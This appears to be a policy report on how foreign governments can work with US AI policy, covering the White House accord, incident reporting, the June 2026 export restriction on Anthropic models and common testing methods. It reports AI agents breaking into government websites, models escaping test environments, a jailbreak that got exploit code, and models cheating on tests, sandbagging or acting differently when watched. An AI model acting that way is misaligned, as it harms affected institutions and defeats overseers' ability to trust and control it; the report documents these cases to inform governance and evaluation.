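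The outside audit is the most useful promise for governments abroad, but its results may not be comparable across companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can hire a different firm to look for different things. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the report to the US government, let alone AISI.

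Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. A foreign government can easily check whether a company has named an auditor by the December deadline, but it will have more trouble finding out what the auditor was allowed to see.

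At the same meeting, the participants repeated the US government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Allied governments, which rely on much of the same encryption, may well agree, but they would need the technical evidence to judge for themselves.

All the signatories are American, as are all the companies on the White House's list for the December meeting. The published terms set no nationality requirement, but they also give no procedure for joining. Cohere or Mistral could adopt the four layers without an invitation, but they would still be absent from the regular meetings where the signatories plan to write safety standards and best practices. Those standards could later become conditions for selling to American customers. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so European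 officials may find the accord a useful starting point when they ask Meta about its controls.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

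The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Gold (2026) instead counts from 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February (*White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity and other risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

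Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). His list did not include allied governments. Australian, British or Canadian officials who want the report to recommend warning foreign victims should say so before February.

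Incident reporting is one of the Force's priorities. When the Force first met, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton will help run a working group on the accord. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

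The Force is nevertheless considering a legal duty to report. In an interview on 17 October, Clayton gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. He said the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible when its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, 2026). This position is tougher than the accord's, and US officials seem to have taken it because American agencies were among the victims. Australia has the same complaint about its health statistics portal.

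For now the US government has only voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, contains ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions does not count as uninstructed.

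This differs from the usual idea of a serious incident, which depends on the harm done. An agent that escapes its test environment but damages nothing can be a control incident without being a serious one. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the incident is serious, but the model may have done exactly what the criminal asked, so a company could follow the American guidance faithfully without reporting the incident under it.

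The practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. The government bodies to be notified are American. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should meet their legal duties to CISA and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign agency's website, that agency is presumably an affected party, so the guidance gives OpenAI a reason to contact the Australian government. A foreign government that hasn't been attacked is told nothing until the company informs the public.

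NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response and set up a community of specialists to exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. When NIST announced the workshop behind these plans, it listed "national and global alignment" as an aim. The guidance is probably the easiest place for other governments to propose common definitions, because it is still changing and involves no foreign regulation.

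### Washington and the states

The federal approach is almost entirely voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish anything, but officials in other countries, such as Canada, can read the frameworks published under SB 53.

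The administration wants to replace this patchwork with a single national policy. In December 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a legislative proposal for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) presents the June 2026 order as building on this one. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike down such laws or Congress to override them.

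On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the work of the group the attorney general announced in January. It will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI and deal with misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). The same officials may therefore help allies catch hackers and prepare lawsuits against US states such as California.

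Congress has had proposals to work from since June. OpenAI suggested "reverse federalism", its term for a federal law that would adopt the contents of recent and pending state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

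The November elections make Congress less likely to remove the states' rules without replacing them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. With those majorities in place, any law overriding the states' rules would need Democratic votes and would probably have to include replacements.

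Australia, which is drafting its own law, could borrow the duties in SB 53. The largest developers would then already have done much of the work needed to comply, and the US government would find it harder to call the law an unusual burden on American firms. The administration may object anyway, since it objects to burdensome state laws at home.

### The embassy briefing in Ottawa

In a July 2026 briefing on AI, a US Embassy official in Ottawa told reporters that the United States and Canada already work together on export controls to stop other countries from stealing technology, and increasingly on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The official saw "no issue" with Canada promoting its own companies, as long as this did not come at the expense of "the best technology". Canadian firms have joined American-led groups that export AI systems.

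Global News, which reported on the briefing, found that the main differences were over trust and safety. Canada is preparing privacy and online harms laws that could impose large fines on companies, including American ones. The official declined to comment on those bills but said that AI firms were "best suited" to find out what consumers care about and respond to it. The official also said that "pro-innovation regulation does not mean no regulation" and called for flexible, risk-based rules.

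The official also said it "doesn't make sense" for Canada to build every layer of AI technology itself, because this would be slow and expensive. Solomon, Canada's AI minister, partly agrees. He had called the United States Canada's "biggest partner" a month earlier, although the alliances section of Canada's national strategy does not mention the US as a partner. The official's remarks seem to allow Canada's later investment in Cohere.

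The official spoke anonymously and before the autumn's policies, so the July briefing is weak evidence of what Washington would accept now. By October, Clayton was talking about requiring companies to address harms, which would have been out of place in that briefing. But he meant duties to the American government, and an ally that proposes that companies owe it similar duties should still expect resistance.

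### Washington's position on each part of the cooperation

| Part | Supports | Tolerates or leaves open | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary early access for the US government (Federal Register) | Foreign bodies as "trusted partners": the order neither includes nor excludes them (Federal Register) | Foreign rules on US technology that it considers burdensome (NIST) |
| Tests | Common technical methods developed in the Network (NIST) | Company-chosen auditors with no common testing method (Business Standard) | Chinese influence in international governance bodies (Global News) |
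| Reporting | Voluntary reports of control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA (The Vanguard USA) | A legal duty to report to the US government, now under consideration (MeriTalk) | Late notification of the US government (Stan) |
| Channels | A clearinghouse in which US agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators share software vulnerabilities (Federal Register) | Direct contact between a company and foreign victims, as "affected parties" (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No stated objection to channels with allies |

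## How governments abroad get access to models

An institute that wants to test a closed American model needs the developer's consent or the legal power to require access. How much it learns depends on its level of access, because each level lets it answer different questions.

### Levels of access

| Level | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do, and how well the safeguards hold | What the model could do without its safeguards |
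| Interface with safeguards reduced | What someone could do after defeating the safeguards | Why the model acted as it did |
| Reasoning traces and logs | What an agent did at each step, and whether it cheated or suspected a test | Whether the written reasoning reflects what really produced the answer |
| Weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside the network | The training data, and any safeguards that run outside the model |
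| People and records inside the company | What happened during training, and how staff use unreleased models | Whatever the company leaves out |

The public interface is a poor place to measure a model's ability. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence, has fewer. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The user sees a notice, but an automated test that ignored the notice would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

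A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Companies often show customers only a summary of it. A tester who has the full trace and a log of the model's actions has a better chance of telling whether the model couldn't break into a server or held back because it suspected a test.

Access to a model's weights gives a government the deepest technical access, but it would not have helped one discover the break-in at the Australian health statistics portal, because the evidence was presumably in OpenAI's logs.

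Deeper access also creates more ways for a model, or a method of misusing it, to leak. RUSI, a British defence think tank, ran workshops on this problem with evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies, and drew up a matrix of access types and their risks. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* nevertheless recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical work.

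### Four routes to a model

The UK institute gets access mostly through voluntary agreements. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Typically the developer gives the institute a private connection to an unreleased model, and the institute tests it and shares the findings before release. The developer then decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

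This has worked well by the standards of voluntary schemes. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models in under two years (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But when a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3, Narayan declined to comment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion probably helps to keep companies willing, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice that a company has stopped cooperating.

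A developer can also give access to the UK institute and the US centre together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both bodies testing the company's systems at various stages of development. This route fits US policy best, since American evaluators see the model at least as early as the foreign ones. But other governments may learn less from it than they used to. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that, days after the June 2026 executive order, officials told the US centre to stop publishing its evaluations.

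The EU has a legal route. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. The Act lets it proceed in steps:

1. The Commission sends the provider a binding request for documents or other information, with a deadline. It can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
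3. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could in principle apply to every level in the table. But the Act covers models on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, so the AI Office has much less power over an unreleased prototype or a model offered only to American customers.

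The last route, downloading open weights, needs nobody's permission but works only for models whose developers have published them.

Governments without access can also learn from one that has it. Under an agreement signed in May 2026, the British and Australian institutes share research findings, testing methods and information about what frontier models can do, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The announcement does not mention sharing access to the models, so Australia still depends on Britain's access or its own arrangements with developers.

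### The June 2026 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

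Anthropic argued that this was a poor reason to withdraw the model. It repeated the work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. They found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could also write the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. But if Anthropic was right, the order did little to limit what attackers could do and took a useful tool away from defenders.

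A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release (in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic says that the institute also helped to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, in a joint effort that took thousands of hours. But the directive, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments or safety testers, so British evaluators lost access to models they had helped to test.

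Businesses abroad also lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic had never given European banks access to Mythos, so they did not lose it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The EU was already asking for access to study what Mythos might do to banks' systems.

Anthropic worked with the US government to restore access to the models. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and researchers from the US centre tested the safeguards before and after the change. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic in writing that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but the foreign organisations in Project Glasswing,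 Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, still had no access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic also promised to give designated US officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to warn the officials about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for their tests. It hopes these arrangements could become a template for global coordination, but it did not make the same promises to any other government. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

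### What became of "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the directive. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, several delegations talked, mainly with Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners". Reuters' sources said these could be countries or companies. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), President Macron then took up the idea with the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and wanted European access to the best models.

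The leaders did not agree on a scheme. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The controls ended two weeks later, which removed the allies' most urgent reason to finish the negotiation.

The idea was also vague about what partners would use their access for. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders who use models to find and fix flaws. A bank that wants to patch its software needs a working model and a support contract. An institute that wants to know what an attacker could do needs the same model with its safeguards reduced, preferably before release. A scheme could easily meet the bank's needs without giving the institute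 anything new.

The term remained in use mainly in American programmes for companies. In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term arrangement (Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later described a sought-after programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models, and reported widespread confusion about how it works. No comparable list of trusted countries appears to have followed.

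Membership of other American alliances does not guarantee access either. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals, while the restrictions were still in force. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another Pax Silica declaration and set up five working groups. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, the groups cover the protection of supply chains, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, which is different from letting allies test models.

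Allies instead got access case by case. In September, Anthropic did not give the UK institute its new Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. This explanation was weak. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

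Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This could have happened under a rule that the Americans review models first, if they finished with Astra early enough. Under such a rule, the British might lose a few days, or they might be unable to test a model before release at all if the American review lasted until launch day.

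The US government reversed its position about two weeks after the request became public. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported the reversal on 11 October. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. When a reporter pressed him on how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The trusted partners idea has thus produced one visible concession, to one country, and the US government could withdraw it.

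### The export control law

The US Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters normally check whether their product is on a control list. The department can also write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product, which is much faster than changing the list.

The law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in California, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to Canada. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, ended the licence requirement for five kinds of transfer. For a Canadian evaluator they would look roughly like this:

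- **Export:** an American company gives the Canadian institute access in Ottawa.
- **Re-export:** the institute passes the model to its British counterpart.
- **In-country transfer:** the institute passes it to a university laboratory in Montreal.
- **Deemed export:** a Canadian evaluator works with the model while on secondment to the US centre.
- **Deemed re-export:** the institute shares it with a French member of its staff in Ottawa.

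A licence for one institute might therefore not cover its partners, its contractors or all of its employees. That is a particular problem for the AI Office, which recruits from across the EU. Canada can usually import American dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) without a licence, but the June directive, as Anthropic described it, applied to Canadians as it did to other foreigners.

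It is less clear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers but not the weights or source code, and the department had generally treated remote computing services as outside these rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warns that companies may have to control access through other software and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. An institute's automated tests would be an example. Anthropic complied and the department soon lifted the controls, so no court tested the legal theory.

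Open weights are much harder to control this way because the regulations generally do not apply to software that is already public.

An institute could ask the Commerce Department for a standing authorisation now, while no restriction is in force. The authorisation should name the institute and cover its staff of every nationality, its contractors and its joint-testing partners. The regulations already contain an exception for some exports to cooperating governments, so the request would have a precedent. The authorisation would not bind a determined administration, but it would prevent officials from accidentally cutting off allied testers in a hurried directive.

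### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This arrangement is closest to the last of the five levels of access. The Australian government waited months for an email, but an evaluator with a desk, a staff login and the right to ask questions might learn within hours about a break-in during training.

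No foreign institute appears to be among the embedded evaluators so far. The promises cover third parties in general, so they do not rule one out. But the June directive applied even to foreign nationals employed by Anthropic, so a British evaluator in the San Francisco office would also have lost access to Fable 5. A foreign government that asks to embed an evaluator should request export clearance at the same time.

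A foreign institute should ask for terms that let its evaluator do the job. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make this kind of access produce useful results. The evaluator must be able to choose which records to examine, report a bad finding without the company's approval, and stay on after doing so. The evaluator also needs permission to send findings home. Without it, the institute gains little more than experience for one member of staff.

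### How far testing abroad depends on US consent

One argument is that governments abroad depend on the United States for access to models. The US government showed in June that it can cut off every foreign user of an American model with one letter. In September, Anthropic apparently followed a request without a legal order. On this view, the UK institute can test only what the US government lets it test, despite its money and staff.

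The AI Security Institute can still produce independent results despite relying on this consent. In April 2026 it evaluated an early version of Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from its work. In May it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. The institute was able to publish both findings, although neither was flattering to the American industry. Its ability to do so matters more if the US centre has stopped publishing its evaluations.

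But the institute needed the developers' cooperation to get early access, and the US government had not yet objected. Its record is good evidence that needing American consent need not compromise its results, but gives little reason to think it could do its work without that consent.

After Anthropic reportedly skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A law would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the US government opposed access, because a company under a US export order would have to break one country's law or the other's.

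The EU is in a stronger position because it can shut companies out of a large market. If OpenAI wants to sell a model in Europe, it has a strong commercial reason to answer the AI Office, and to persuade Washington to let it do so. A Commission spokesman said in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", but in the same remarks he said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. The Commission had to ask because Mythos was not on general sale in Europe, so a threat to ban it would have put little pressure on Anthropic.

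The Commission would also find it hard to carry out its threat to remove a leading model from the market, because Europeans would lose access to it. At Evian, European leaders complained that they were losing access to American models, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that it was in both sides' interest for European citizens and companies to use the best ones safely (The National (2026)). The threat is therefore most credible when the Commission demands something smaller, such as documents or a test connection, because complying is easier for a company than leaving Europe.

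Governments abroad can use open-weight models from outside the United States, such as Mistral's Large 4 and its Chinese rivals, without American consent. The UK's AI Security Institute tests open models partly to see how abilities spread beyond the leading companies, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These tests cannot reveal a dangerous ability that only an unreleased American model has.

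The argument for dependence holds for early access to closed American models, which gives the most warning. It holds partly for released closed models, since the June directive removed Fable 5 after launch, but not for open weights. An institute that expects another interruption should test new American models as soon as it gets them and save the full logs, which it can still analyse after losing the model.

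## Common methods for testing models

An institute can learn little from another institute's saved logs unless it knows how the test was run. The first institute may have allowed more time for reasoning, or accepted "0.5" as an answer where the second accepts only "1/2". A shared standard has to settle such details, or at least require evaluators to record them.

The institutes' main attempt so far at common testing methods is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, who don't work for the model's developer. It covers automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and grades the answers, often with a second model as the judge. New evaluators are likely to start with this kind of test, and the Network assumes they will use existing tests rather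 than build their own.

### How the institutes reached the guidance

The work began in December 2025 at the San Diego meeting, where members discussed testing with researchers and companies. In February 2026 the UK institute published the results in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state their objective in advance;
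- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
- check their results for errors;
- report each evaluation separately;
- put the main findings in plain language;
- show how uncertain the results are and whether they hold outside the test;
- consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently there.

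The members had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole system rather than only the model inside it.

Three institutes have since published their own answers, which AISI summarises. The Canadian paper covers disclosure. The French institute, writing about priorities, advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform, start with light tests, and go deeper only if those find something. Singapore's institute, writing about whole systems, recommends using realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself.

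NIST had published its own draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the US centre's experience of testing frontier models with American companies. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document covers much of the same material as the first two parts and leaves out most of the third. The main thing it adds is more advice on elicitation, much of it from the UK institute.

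### Deciding what to measure

An evaluator should begin by writing down the purpose of the test. Choosing between two models for an office may require a different test from judging whether a model could help a hacker. The Network gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. The scoring should reflect whether the company worries more about missing good candidates or about letting weak ones through.

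The evaluator then defines the construct, the specific ability to be measured. "Good at chemistry" is too vague, but a test can measure whether a model "answers graduate-level chemistry questions without looking anything up." The evaluator should also state what the definition excludes, and measure distinct skills separately. If the chemistry questions all depend on reading complicated tables, a model may score low because it misreads the tables, even if it knows the chemistry.

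A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity if the result holds outside the test. A multiple-choice exam on laboratory technique might fairly test what a model knows but poorly predict whether it could guide a beginner through an experiment.

Automation makes this harder, because evaluators can drift towards testing abilities that are easy to grade by computer. The Network acknowledges this problem and recommends that evaluators choose automated grading deliberately and compare the automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers. This is good advice, since many of the abilities that worry governments are hard to grade automatically.

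### Choosing a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to test models. It is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. A benchmark is also of little use for comparing models if they all score close to zero.

A test is contaminated if a model saw the questions, or others in the same format, during training. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Questions are harder to keep private when institutes share them to repeat each other's tests, because every copy could leak.

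The Network also tells evaluators to read some of the questions themselves and to look for a baseline, such as the score of human experts. Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is strong or weak. The number of questions also matters. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. Governments usually want to know the second, which a small benchmark can estimate only roughly.

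### The same prompt or the best prompt

When comparing models, the Network separates how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator grades them. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ depending on the purpose.

Suppose an evaluator gives 50 maths questions to two models, A and B, and tells both to reply with the final answer only. Model A reasons before it replies, so the instruction doesn't hurt its performance. Model B reasons by writing out the steps in its reply, which the instruction forbids. The evaluator then looks for the best prompt for each model, lets B show its working, and grades the final answers as before.

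| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both: final answer only | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Best prompt found for each | 36 of 50 (72%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

The common prompt understated B's score by 26 percentage points. A's nine-question lead has disappeared, and B now leads by three, which is too few to show that B is better. The first row is more relevant to a company whose software accepts only a bare answer. The second is more relevant to a government that wants to know what a criminal could get from the models, since a criminal would try more than one prompt.

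Tuning prompts creates another problem, because an evaluator who tries enough of them will find one that does well by luck. If 40 prompts each had a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the best of them would typically score about 84% on a 50-question test. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, so luck would still raise the best score, but by less.

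The Network recommends dividing the questions into three groups that don't overlap. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompts on 70–80% of the total, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at them beforehand. According to the Network, mixing these groups is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Reserving 20% to 30% of a 200-question benchmark for the final score leaves only 40 to 60 questions. This avoids one error but may make the result too imprecise to use. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

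Comparisons also depend on how hard the evaluator tried. If one institute spends a week on a model and another spends an afternoon, the second may wrongly conclude that the model is weak. The Network recommends recording every setting that evaluators tried and discarded, but it does not suggest a common level of effort. Institutes could solve most of this problem by publishing both the score from a common prompt and the best score they found, along with the hours and computing power they spent finding the best score.

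### Settings that change a score

Evaluators also have to choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The Network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider's servers group requests together. Another setting is reasoning effort, and raising it usually increases both the score and the cost. Two companies may also serve the same model differently, for example if one uses a compressed version or limits how much text the model can take in. Evaluators should record all of this, and whether the safeguards were on.

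The rule for combining repeated attempts can matter more than any of these settings. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task and gets nine attempts at each:

- Its average score is 20%.
- If one success is enough, it solves about 87% of the tasks.
- If it has to succeed in most of its attempts, it solves about 2%.

The 87% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, since one success is enough. A hospital that wants to rely on the model would use the 2% figure instead. The Network lets evaluators choose which rule to use, but tells them to match it to the purpose and state which one they used.

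When evaluators have no simple way to check whether an answer is right, they often use another model as the judge. The Network recommends giving the judge a detailed rubric, which describes what an answer must contain for each grade, and comparing its grades with human grades. Evaluators can also use several judges and see how often they agree.

### Running and debugging the test

The advice on code is standard software practice. The Network recommends that evaluators number each version, build the test from parts they can replace separately, and explain what the test measures. It also recommends trying a few questions first to catch mistakes before paying for a full run. Evaluators should keep complete logs, including the judge's, and record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the code.

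Testers should expect to find problems that may not show up in an average score. A model may cheat by looking up answers online, deleting a check that it would have failed, or finding a solution that someone left in the test environment. It may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, possibly without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. It may also refuse a request so subtly that the refusal looks like a lack of ability.

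Evaluators need to read transcripts, especially of failed runs and strange answers. If there are thousands, they can use another model to search for cheating or refusals, as long as they check a sample of its findings by hand.

The Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to find out whether a provider is serving a damaged copy of the model. But an evaluator who looks for errors only when the results disagree will tend to shift their own results towards the developer's figures. Checking a few runs that agree with the published scores would help reduce this bias.

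In preregistration, evaluators decide which experiments to run and review a draft of the report before they start work on the model. The Network describes this as best practice, but only in the glossary, and it should be in the main steps too.

### What the guidance leaves out

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the Network left out: development of new tests, interpretation of results, tests of agents and safeguards, expert assessments, propensity evaluations (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), human uplift studies (how much a model helps people), and open-world evaluations. These include most of the tests that governments need for the risks they fear most.

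The main concern about cyberattacks is an agent that can plan and carry out an intrusion over many hours, which a quiz about software vulnerabilities can't test. Agent tests can themselves cause harm. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Network refers readers to other documents for advice on keeping agents contained, including AI 800-2 and METR's protocol.

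The risk of losing control of a model depends largely on how the model tends to behave, which a capability score doesn't measure. To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators have to test the model's safeguards against someone actively trying to defeat them.

Assessing whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons requires several kinds of evidence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but they do not show whether a beginner could make anything with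 the answers, which researchers have to test by watching people try.

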